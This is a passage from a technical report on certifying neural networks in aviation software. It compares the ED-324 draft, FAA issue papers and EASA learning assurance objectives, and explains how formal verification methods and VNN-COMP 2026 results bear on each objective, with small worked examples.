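The last group shows where the standard's assumptions fail. It includes identifying derived requirements, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, covering low-level requirements with tests, and achieving statement coverage. (The team did not carry out the fifth, an analysis of how software components exchange data and control, but considers it achievable by conventional means.) For these objectives, the team again used no proof and relied on the second network to compensate for missing evidence about the first. This works only to the extent that the two networks are independent.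 The published measurements show how closely the networks' detections matched on simulated images, but not how often both made the same mistake.

### A separate layer for machine learning

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee first examined whether existing standards could be applied to machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (SAE AIR6988/EUROCAE ER-022, 2021) compares the standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware with a typical machine learning project. SAE describes it as an analysis of how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its concerns include requirements and designs that exist only as data, the quality of training data, and unintended behaviour that conventional verification is poorly suited to finding. Both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns.

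The committee's draft, ED-324, leaves DO-178C unchanged and adds a layer above it. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes the ML constituent as a level between the system and the item, which is an individual piece of software or hardware. Under the draft, a constituent can contain several items, as when one processor prepares camera images and another runs the network, or it can be part of a single item, such as a small network inside a larger program. In both cases, engineers specify the constituent, manage its data, and train and verify the model in the new layer. They then implement the result under the unchanged software and hardware standards.

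The best argument for this structure is that ordinary software keeps its settled rules and only the learned function needs new objectives. DO-333 would continue to govern proofs about inference code, while proofs about the learned function would mostly serve the new layer's objectives. An authority could still use DO-333 to judge whether those proofs are trustworthy, but could not determine from it alone which of the new objectives they satisfy. The boundary between the layers needs its own evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that engineers cannot establish at the level of individual items whether the implemented model is faithful to the trained one, and must assess this after integration.

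The first issue of the standard covers only models that are trained by supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer, and that stop learning before they enter service. It applies up to level C and the equivalent levels for ground systems, so an applicant cannot use it for a function that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE also exclude information security and human factors, and leave techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains by reward and penalty, to a second issue.

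In their presentation, they equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted amount of error. This is hard to reconcile with the presentation's statement that a deployed model is either correct or incorrect, and it suggests that much will depend on statistical evidence. The FAA is concerned instead that the draft concentrates on the development process at the expense of the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants requirements, and evidence from the deployed system, on six characteristics: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Proofs could bound a network's sensitivity or its behaviour over a range of inputs, but expected error and confidence are statistical quantities.

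Publication of the standard, ED-324, has been delayed. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a public consultation in August 2025. At that time, the committee planned to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish in June. EUROCAE's page for the committee lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the next meeting is listed for 7 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to use the standard without them.

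### Agreement case by case

An applicant who does not want to wait can negotiate with the FAA, which uses issue papers to record how it and an applicant will resolve a novel or disputed certification question. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* states that existing practices do not consider assurance requirements for learning from data, but the agency's policy is to keep existing processes wherever they work and to agree on special methods only where they clearly do not. Case-by-case agreements let engineers and regulators judge evidence for a real function before they write general rules. But other companies learn little from an agreement they cannot read, and Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that authorities publish more detailed papers for common uses.

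The paper's main example is the Recommended Cruise Level function, a neural network from Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the three authors. The network recommends cruise altitudes and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a level D function for the trial, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

Collins gave the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The white paper also explained where the training data came from and how the engineers trained the network, and it reported tests showing that the trained model met its accuracy and reliability requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards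 for particular kinds of equipment. The network received no relief from assurance for being only one component of a larger program.

Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no proof among this evidence. That fits the approach to level D in Cofer's slides, where engineers test the software against its requirements as a black box and don't have to show that it contains no unintended function. For a network, Cofer would add the operational design domain, the training and verification data, and a description of the basic architecture, which is close to what Collins supplied.

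Cofer's slides also propose a second starting point, which is simple networks at levels up to A. Their inputs would be a few well-defined numbers, each with a known minimum and maximum, and no images. The applicant would follow a full learning assurance process and justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Neither the runway-sign study nor the Collins agreement tested whether an authority would accept a proof as that justification.

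## What robustness and reachability proofs establish

Verification papers call networks "robust" or "safe" based on very different proofs. One proof may cover every input a function can receive, while another covers only small changes to a single example. An authority asked to give credit for a proof has to know which inputs the proof covers and what it guarantees about the outputs.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the differences:

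y = f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Here ReLU(z) means max(0, z), and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The requirement is that y must never exceed 1.2.

### Properties of inputs and outputs

Most proofs about networks establish an input-output property. It consists of a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and it holds if

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

In the example, X is the whole square of possible inputs and Y contains every number up to 1.2. The upper limit in the altitude limiter has the same form. A valid proof can still be of little use if X is tiny or Y is so wide that almost any output is acceptable.

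Local robustness is an input-output property in which X is a small box around one known input x₀:

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, f(x) is acceptable.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single input. For a classifier, "acceptable" usually means the same class as at x₀; for a network that returns a number, it means within some tolerance. In the example, y is 0.8 at the point (0.9, 0.5). If each input can change by up to 0.05, both hidden units stay positive, so y = 2x₁ − 1, which lies between 0.7 and 0.9. If the cockpit shows a caution whenever y exceeds 0.5, the caution stays on throughout the box. The proof does not show that the caution should be on, because a network can be locally robust around an input that it gets wrong.

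Aviation guidance uses the word "robustness" for something else. EASA defines it as the ability to maintain performance "under all foreseeable conditions". For an ML constituent this includes adverse conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs that an adversary has chosen to mislead the network. Local robustness is closer to what EASA calls the stability of the model:

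if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, for x and x′ in X.

Verification papers usually write ε for the distance between inputs, which adds to the confusion. In this formula x can be any point in X, whereas local robustness fixes x at one example. A thousand local robustness proofs therefore give evidence about stability around a thousand separate examples. They are evidence about behavior in fog only if the small boxes around those examples contain foggy inputs.

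A global Lipschitz bound would establish stability everywhere at once. It is a number L such that

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′ in X.

Any δ up to ε/L then satisfies the stability formula. In the example, y never changes by more than twice the largest change in an input, so L = 2, and keeping the input changes below 0.05 keeps the change in y below 0.1. A quick way to find a bound is to multiply the greatest amplification of each layer. Each hidden unit can change by twice the input change, and the output adds two units, so this method gives 4. This bound is valid but twice as large as necessary, because the input changes that move one hidden unit fastest leave the other unchanged. In a deep network the excess can multiply from layer to layer until the bound is useless. Even a tight bound is not evidence of correctness, since a network that always returns zero has L = 0.

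Monotonicity means that the output never falls when one input rises and the others stay the same:

if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

The example is monotonic in x₁ but not in x₂. When x₁ is 0.5, y equals the distance between x₂ and 0.5, so y falls and then rises as x₂ increases. Monotonicity is useful when engineers know which way the output should move but not its exact value. For instance, a sensor reading that indicates more wear should not lengthen a component's estimated life. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists monotonicity among the properties that Collins Aerospace proposed for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft equipment. Those properties are also local, because they concern shifts of 5% to 20% from particular data points.

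Stability, Lipschitz bounds and monotonicity compare two runs of the network, so a verifier has to analyse two copies of it together. The competition's specification language could not express such properties until its 2026 version. That year's competition included 50 monotonicity queries about collision-avoidance networks, and four verifiers found a violation in every one.

### Reachable sets

The reachable set of a network contains every output it can produce from the inputs in X:

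R = { f(x) : x in X }.

In the example, R is the interval from 0 to 1. An input-output property holds exactly when R lies inside Y. For a large network, R can consist of an enormous number of pieces, so most tools calculate a simpler set that is certain to contain it. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) describes one method, in which a solver takes a chosen direction a and finds a number b such that a·f(x) ≤ b for every x in X. Repeating this in several directions encloses R in a shape with flat sides. If the shape fits inside Y, the property holds. Otherwise, the network may violate the property, or the shape may be too large.

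The quality of such an enclosure is limited by how well each hidden unit is described. For units with a curved response, Khalife and colleagues fit quadratic inequalities to sample points on the curve. An inequality that fits the samples may fail between them, so they separately check each one and use only those they can prove over the unit's whole range.

A network that controls an aircraft also affects its own later inputs. Let s be the state of the aircraft, such as its altitude and speed, and let g be a model that gives the next state from the present one and the network's command. The reachable sets of this closed loop are

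R₀ = the possible starting states, and Rₖ₊₁ = { g(s, f(s)) : s in Rₖ }.

The loop is safe for N steps if none of the sets R₀ to R_N contains an unsafe state.

Overestimates can grow quickly in a loop. Suppose an aircraft starts within 100 feet of its selected altitude, and once a second a network commands a correction of half the deviation d. (A ReLU network can calculate this exactly, as ½ReLU(−d) − ½ReLU(d).) The deviation halves every second and is below 0.1 feet after ten. An analysis that keeps only the range of each quantity adds a deviation between −100 and 100 feet to a correction between −50 and 50 feet, and gets a range of ±150 feet. After ten steps its range is more than ±5,700 feet. The analysis is sound, but it doesn't account for the fact that the correction always opposes the deviation. Better tools track such relationships.

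Engineers can also prove safety without following the loop step by step, by finding a set S of safe states such that g(s, f(s)) lies in S whenever s does. A system that starts in S then never leaves it. The 2026 competition's cersyve benchmark uses this idea for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three verifiers settled all 12 of its queries. Another benchmark concerns a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its queries test whether a certain function of the state always decreases, which would show that the controller brings the quadrotor back to its target. This benchmark models the quadrotor with a small network that researchers trained to approximate the real motion, so a proof applies to the approximation. Under DO-333, the applicant would have to justify the assumption that such a model is accurate.

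### One requirement checked by three methods

The simplest way to check that y ≤ 1.2 is to calculate with ranges. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 each lie between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit is therefore between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2, which does not prove the requirement. The bound is too high because the first unit reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and the second only at (1, 1), so they cannot both reach 1 on the same input.

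A linear relaxation keeps the connection to the inputs. When z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) bends at zero, but it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

Replacing both units with this line gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

The result is better than 2 because the x₂ terms cancel, but it is still not good enough. At the point (1, 0.5), the line allows each hidden unit to be 0.75, while the real value of each is 0.5.

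The third method splits the problem into cases by whether each hidden unit's input is positive or negative. Within each case, the network is a linear function.

| First unit's input | Second unit's input | Formula for y | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Negative | Positive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

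The true maximum is 1, so the network meets the requirement. The first two methods gave correct bounds of 2 and 1.5, but neither bound is evidence for the requirement.

### How verifiers use these methods

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes several families of verifier that automate these steps. One uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which look for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic constraints. The verifier gives the solver the network's formula, the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the requirement, in this case y > 1.2. Any values that satisfy all of these are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exist, the requirement holds. A solver called Reluplex starts with trial values and repairs them one constraint at a time. It splits a hidden unit into its positive and negative cases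 only after having to repair that unit too often, which avoids listing every case at the start.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the choice of case as a number p that must be 0 or 1. If the input z of a hidden unit lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, its output h must satisfy

0 ≤ h ≤ p·u  and  z ≤ h ≤ z − l(1 − p).

These constraints force h to equal z when p = 1 and to equal zero when p = 0. A solver then searches for the largest possible y. If p may be a fraction, the constraints permit every point up to the straight line of the linear relaxation. At (1, 0.5), for instance, p = 0.75 permits h = 0.75. The relaxed problem is much easier to solve, but its largest y is again 1.5.

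Bound propagation carries linear bounds through the network layer by layer. This is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. Developers have found ways to tighten the bounds. For example, when a unit's input z can have either sign, αz is a valid lower bound on its output h for any α between 0 and 1, and a program can adjust α for thousands of units to get the best final bounds.

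Branch-and-bound combines fast bounds with splitting. The verifier first calculates a bound for the whole problem. If that is inconclusive, it divides the problem in two, bounds each part, and continues only with the unresolved parts. In the example, the relaxation gives a bound of 1.5, so the verifier might split on the first hidden unit. Where that unit's input is negative, the unit contributes nothing and the relaxation gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1, which settles that case. Where it is positive, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier also splits on the second unit, and both halves then have a maximum of 1. The verifier has examined three final cases instead of four, and in a large network such savings can determine whether it finishes.

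A verifier can divide the inputs instead of splitting on the hidden units. If it cuts the square into four equal strips along x₂ and calculates new straight lines for each strip, the relaxation gives bounds of 1.2, 1.15, 1.15 and 1.2, all of which meet the requirement. This approach works well when there are few inputs, because each additional input is another dimension to divide.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of a full answer

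DO-333 requires an analysis method to be sound but does not require it to be complete. A complete verifier can settle every query if it has enough time. Range calculation and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete, so when they fail to prove a requirement, it may be false or just hard to prove. If the requirement had been y ≤ 0.9, they would again have given upper bounds of 2 and 1.5. A complete method would return a counterexample such as (1, 0), where y is 1. In practice every verifier has a time limit, so even a complete one sometimes ends without an answer.

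It can be hard to tell an unsound verifier from a sound one by results alone. SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs, searches around the extremes, and may report a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox answered all 32 queries correctly on one benchmark and all 60 on another, but the organisers penalised two of its 21 answers on a third. Knowing which tool produced a result is not always enough to tell whether the result is sound either. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, uses sound reachability methods but also includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

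Complete verification can take a long time because of the number of cases. If k hidden units can have inputs of either sign, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about 10¹⁵ for k = 50. Units whose inputs keep the same sign throughout X don't need to be split into cases. Urban and Miné report an experiment in which the running time depended much more on the number of units with undetermined signs than on the total number of units. Small boxes are easier to verify partly because fewer units change sign within them.

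No way of choosing splits is likely to remove the problem entirely, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would also provide a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. One of them is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". A hidden unit can represent this clause as ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if at least one of the three variables is 1, and 1 if all are 0. A benchmark in the 2026 competition turns 100 instances of 3-SAT, with up to 100 variables each, into networks. Four verifiers solved all of them, so NP-completeness does not show that the network in a particular aircraft will be hard to verify.

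### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which developers enter their verifiers on a shared set of problems. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track contained 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. Each query consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, which was 20 seconds in the largest benchmark. The five tools that settled the most queries were:

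| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 61% |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It also came first the year before, when seven tools completed the competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck is a new tool that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

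The competition also gives some idea of how much branch-and-bound adds. SuperSimple, which its developer entered as a baseline, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison exaggerates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and could not handle some benchmarks.

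A figure of 94% does not mean that α,β-CROWN would settle 94% of the queries about a new avionics network. The teams vote on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and some proposers remove queries that are too easy. Almost a third of the queries concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants), and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Without them its share is 91%. Results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

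| Subject of the queries | Parameters per network | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Images, small transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
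| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 | 22 |
| Images, one very large network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The earliest verifier that Urban and Miné describe was tested on a network with three hidden neurons, so handling 138 million parameters is a large advance. But some of the queries about the larger network let only a single pixel change. Urban and Miné also report that, in earlier work on networks of this kind, performance depended more on the size of the input set than on the size of the network. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than the 138-million-parameter network, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the benchmark contains few properties known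 to be false, so it is a weak check on that result. On the traffic-sign networks, every answer the tools gave was a counterexample.

Before the competition, Kaulen, who proposed one of the benchmarks, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness queries about six image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%, and those queries used about 35 days of computing. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network. Of two networks with the same task and number of layers, the wider one had more than twice as many timeouts. Developers had trained all six networks with a method intended to make them provably robust, so a network trained only for accuracy might well have more timeouts.

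An unsettled query may concern a true property that is hard to prove or a false one whose counterexample the search missed, so an applicant can't assume it is harmless. A certification argument would need to deal with each unsettled query, for instance by dividing the input box further, allowing more time, or restricting the conditions in which the aircraft uses the network.

### How much of the input space local proofs cover

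Many of the competition's queries concern only inputs close to a single example. In 2024 EASA observed that, in the current state of research, formal methods "appear to be limited to local evaluations". This is now too pessimistic for some small networks, since the queries in the cersyve benchmark cover an entire bounded state space. For other networks the limitation remains serious.

Suppose a network has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and engineers prove local robustness with δ = 0.05. Each proof covers a box with sides of 0.1, whose volume is

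0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or one hundred-thousandth of the input space. Ten thousand such proofs cover at most a tenth of the space, and less if the boxes overlap. Covering all of it takes at least 100,000 boxes. At one second per proof, that is about 28 hours on one computer, which is quite practical. With ten inputs the same approach needs 10 billion boxes and more than 300 years. Faster verifiers help, but each additional input multiplies the number of boxes by ten.

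Volume may be the wrong measure of coverage, because many combinations of speed, altitude and position never occur in flight. Proofs around recorded flight data may therefore cover a much larger share of real operation than of the input space. But a claim about real operation is a statistical one about where future inputs will fall, and the applicant would need evidence for it. It also offers least protection in rare situations, where there is little recorded data. The faulty altitude limiter with three extra hidden units went wrong only between 12,299 and 12,301 feet, and any number of local proofs around other altitudes would have succeeded.

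Local robustness means that a network's answer stays the same within a box around a given input. A network that chooses between classes cannot have this property at every input, however much computation is available. If it gives more than one answer over a continuous input space, the answer must change somewhere, for example from "no conflict" to "turn left", and inputs close enough to that boundary have neighbours on the other side. Engineers would therefore have to decide where a change of answer is acceptable, because local robustness does not specify this.

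A better way to cover a whole domain is to state one input-output property over all of it and let the verifier divide it into regions. Branch-and-bound then uses small regions only where the property is hard to prove. In the two-input example, four strips were enough to prove the requirement for the whole square, which would have taken 100 boxes with sides of 0.1. But engineers must then specify acceptable outputs for every input in the domain, while local robustness requires only an example and its correct answer.

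## Which learning assurance objectives proofs can satisfy

EASA's learning assurance objectives set out what an applicant has to show about a trained network, as DO-178C's objectives do for conventional code. Proofs can address the objectives that concern the network's outputs over a range of inputs. Other objectives concern the data, the training process or the error rate in service. In Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, the objectives' codes begin with DA for planning and requirements, DM for data management, LM for learning process management, and IMP for implementation, in which engineers turn the trained model into the inference model. EASA mentions formal methods under only two of the verification objectives, LM-13 and IMP-06. To offer a proof for any of the others, an applicant has to argue from the objective's wording that a proof can satisfy it.

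### Anticipated means of compliance

A means of compliance is a method an applicant uses to show that it has met an objective. EASA lists "anticipated" means of compliance, which are methods it expects to be suitable, under many of its objectives. It planned to complete the list using research projects, industry standards and discussions in certification projects.

Certification credit is a decision about particular evidence for a particular product, so an anticipated means of compliance does not itself amount to credit. Before that decision, the applicant writes a plan for learning assurance under objective DA-01, setting out its proposed means of compliance. EASA can then apply the concept paper to the project through a Certification Review Item, which serves much the same purpose as an FAA issue paper. Finally, EASA decides whether the applicant's proofs satisfy the objective.

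EASA states that nothing in the guidance is in itself "any warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval". An applicant could use a method that EASA lists and still fail to get credit, for example because EASA doubts an assumption behind the proof or the tool that produced it. The lists are also not exclusive, so an applicant can propose a proof where EASA mentions only tests.

### The objectives sorted

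The table below sorts the EASA objectives where a proof might seem relevant by the kind of evidence that can meet them. EASA does not sort them this way, so the table relies on their wording. "Alone" means that a suitable proof would be enough to meet that objective, provided EASA accepted the assumptions and the tool.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Can a proof satisfy it? | Reason |
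|---|---|---|---|
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Alone | One proof can cover every input and every disturbance up to a stated size |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion has not harmed the model's properties | Alone | A proof can bound the difference between the two models, if it takes in the final code and arithmetic |
| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the inference model | Alone | As for LM-12, if the proof uses the converted weights and the processor's arithmetic |
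| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements | With other evidence | Some requirements are input-output properties, but others are error rates |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | With other evidence | A proof can compare finished networks, but not every network that training might produce |
| LM-13, IMP-10 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | With other evidence | Many such conditions have no exact mathematical description |
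| IMP-11 | Verify the integrated inference model against its requirements | With other evidence | EASA considers tests necessary |
| LM-16, IMP-12 | Confirm that verification is complete | With other evidence | A proof can show that the ODD is covered, but people must check that no requirement lacks evidence |
| DM-07 (accuracy) | Verify that the data are correct | With other evidence | A logical check can find contradictory examples, but not consistent mistakes |
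| DM-07 (completeness, representativeness) | Verify that the data reflect the ODD | No | The answer depends on how the data compare with real operation |
| LM-04, LM-14 | Provide and verify generalisation bounds | No | The bounds are statistical |
| LM-09, IMP-08 | Evaluate performance on the test data | No | The objective calls for a measurement |

The three objectives marked "alone" depend on a proof that covers the entire ODD. Such a proof is currently practical mainly for small networks with a few numerical inputs. For a larger network with only local proofs, all three objectives would belong in the middle group.

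### Stability of the trained model

LM-12 is the best match for a proof. EASA wants evidence that disturbances such as sensor noise do not upset the output, and the evidence has to cover ordinary inputs, singular points, and the edges and corners of the ODD. The trained altitude limiter is a simple case:

h = max(0, 40,975 − 1.0004x)  and  y = 40,980 − 0.9991h.

If x changes by one foot, h changes by at most 1.0004 and y by at most 0.9991 × 1.0004, or about 0.9995 feet. An error of 10 feet in the selected altitude therefore moves the target by less than 10 feet at any altitude, and testing the trained model could add nothing to this result.

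The applicant must choose the size of the disturbance before the proof begins. Under LM-02, the applicant sets acceptable levels for stability, and EASA wants the disturbance to be representative of the ODD. If the real signal can be wrong by 10 feet, a proof that covers errors up to 1 foot does not meet the objective.

Trying to prove stability can expose a fault even when nobody has specified the correct output. In the faulty limiter with three extra units, the target falls from 12,299 feet to zero when the selected altitude rises by one foot, so the proof would fail there. This makes LM-12 useful against unintended behaviour, although stability alone is not evidence of correctness.

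Whether local proofs around selected inputs can satisfy LM-12 is debatable, but on the more natural reading they support it without satisfying it. LM-12 requires verification "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD", and LM-16 requires the applicant to confirm that coverage, while local proofs leave gaps between the regions they cover. The argument for accepting them is that EASA describes the anticipated evidence as "verification cases", and a local proof is a much stronger case than a single test run. Cofer also describes stability in terms of disturbances around training data points, which is what local proofs address.

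### Requirements, adverse conditions and training

LM-10 calls for verifying the trained model against its requirements. Suppose the limiter's requirement allows an error of up to 50 feet for selected altitudes from 0 to 50,000 feet. The graphs of the network and the requirement both consist of straight pieces, so the error must be greatest where a piece begins or ends, and calculating it at those few points is a complete proof. The largest error is 42 feet, at a selected altitude of zero, so the network meets this requirement across the whole range.

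Few applicants will have only requirements of this kind. LM-10 also covers the requirements the applicant sets for the learning process, including expected performance on the data sets. The runway-sign network had to detect more than 95% of signs, which an applicant can check only by measurement. EASA recommends requirements-based testing for LM-10, along with an analysis showing that test cases cover every requirement. Since EASA recommends these tests but doesn't require them, an applicant could propose proofs for some requirements and tests for the rest, much as Airbus chooses between proof and test for each function.

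EASA calls formal methods "promising" for LM-13, the objective on robustness in adverse conditions, even though these methods are limited to local evaluations. A proof can cover adverse conditions once engineers have described the inputs mathematically. Describing them is easy for an altitude above the normal range and very hard for fog in a camera image.

EASA also suggests using the same tools for adversarial training, which yields no proof. A mixed-integer programming solver can search for inputs that mislead the network, which engineers then add to the training data before retraining. The new network may be more robust, but its weights are different, so no earlier proof applies to it and the engineers have to run the verifier again. EASA warns that returning to the data or the training may also invalidate the test data, in which case the applicant needs a new independent set.

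LM-11 concerns the learning algorithm. The applicant has to analyse how much the result depends on accidents of training, such as a few changed examples, wrong labels or different starting weights. Suppose a second training run on slightly different data produces

h = max(0, 41,010 − 0.9998x)  and  y = 41,005 − 1.0002h.

Calculating both limiters' outputs at the ends of their straight pieces shows that they never differ by more than 56 feet. This result covers only two training runs, and a third might differ more. Because nobody can train on every possible variation of the data, the claim that these runs are typical remains statistical, even though proofs make the comparison between them exact.

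### The inference model

Under IMP-01, the applicant states how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Under IMP-06, it verifies that conversion has preserved the properties that matter. Suppose engineers round the trained limiter's weights to three decimal places:

h = max(0, 40,975 − x)  and  y = 40,980 − 0.999h.

Tests at 10,000, 30,000 and 41,000 feet show differences of about 1, 11 and 0 feet from the trained model. The largest difference is 16.4 feet, at about 40,959 feet. With a tolerance of 15 feet, all three tests would pass, but a verifier would find the violation.

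The engineers could prove that converting the trained model into the inference model changes its output by at most 17 feet. The trained limiter's error is at most 42 feet, so the inference model's error would be at most 59 feet. Analysing the inference model directly gives a tighter bound of 46 feet. This direct analysis also provides evidence for IMP-09, the stability of the inference model, but the engineers have to repeat it after each conversion.

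EASA's guidance on IMP-06 is not entirely consistent. In the introduction to this step, EASA lists formal methods as one option, alongside analysis of the implementation and a check that the test data give the same results. But under the objective, it expects that "specific verification methods", such as formal methods, will be necessary. The stricter version is better founded because agreement on the test data did not reveal the largest difference in the rounded limiter.

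IMP-06 also covers the development of the inference model into software or hardware. A proof about rounded weights therefore satisfies only part of the objective until engineers extend it to the code. Under IMP-05, EASA expects the existing software guidance to govern that code, so DO-333 applies most directly there.

EASA calls requirements-based tests "recommended" for the trained model (LM-10) but "necessary" for the inference model once it is integrated on the aircraft's processor (IMP-11). The applicant has to run these tests on the target platform, and again with representative interfaces, including the sensors that supply the inputs. Proof cannot replace them, just as it cannot replace all tests of object code under DO-333.

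If an applicant moves an approved model to a new processor, EASA expects no change to the evidence for LM-12, so the applicant could keep its proof of the trained model's stability and concentrate on the new implementation.

### Data quality and generalisation

Under DM-07, the applicant verifies the data used for training, validation and testing. One of EASA's suggested checks for completeness is to divide the input space into boxes and count the examples in each. Checking representativeness requires statistical tests of whether the examples follow the distribution found in operation. A proof about the network can't establish either property, because it starts from the trained weights and doesn't examine the data.

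Logic can help a little with the check for accuracy. Suppose two recordings from bearings are almost identical, but one label gives 100 hours of remaining life and the other 400. If the stability requirement allows the estimate to change by at most 50 hours between such similar inputs, the network's errors on the two examples must add up to at least 250 hours, so at least one error must be 125 hours or more. Either a label is wrong, the requirement is too strict, or the inputs lack information the network needs. A program can search the whole data set for such pairs, but this search cannot find labels that are all wrong by the same amount.

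The generalisation bounds in LM-04 and LM-14 limit, with a stated probability, how much worse the network may perform in operation than in development. Proofs do not supply that probability. For a simple function, an applicant might instead analyse the network's gradients to bound its outputs between data points, which Cofer lists as a possible technique. If engineers test the trained limiter every 10 feet, every altitude is within 5 feet of a tested one. The network's output and the correct output can each change by at most 5 feet over that distance. Since the worst tested error is 42 feet, the error at any altitude is at most 52 feet.

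This guarantee holds for every input in the range, which makes it stronger than a statistical bound. But it requires engineers to know how fast the correct answer can change between tests, and the number of tests multiplies with each additional input variable. EASA's anticipated means of compliance for LM-04 come from statistical learning theory, so the applicant would have to persuade EASA to accept this guarantee instead.

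### The ForMuLA study

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied the use of proofs on one industrial network in a project called Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), and published the report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and its output is for maintenance on the ground. DO-178C covers software that runs in aircraft, so the study was not a trial of credit under DO-333.

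The network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same small groups of weights, called filters, at successive positions in its input. Its input is a series of sensor measurements taken at several moments, and its output is a single number. Collins also offered the estimator as a public test problem for verifiers, in three versions with different numbers of filters and different input sizes. All three use only ReLU units. Ladner and colleagues describe the properties that Collins proposed:

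| Property | What must hold | Size of the input set |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (called robustness in the benchmark) | The estimate changes little when some inputs change | 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% |
| Monotonicity | The estimate moves in the expected direction when a measurement shifts | Shifts of 5% to 20% |
| If-then | The estimate lies in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges | Several widths of range |

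An if-then property might require a short estimated life whenever certain vibration readings are high. This kind of property corresponds most closely to LM-10, because engineers derive it from what they know about bearings. The other two properties are local. A script picks random points from the test data and generates a stability or monotonicity query around each.

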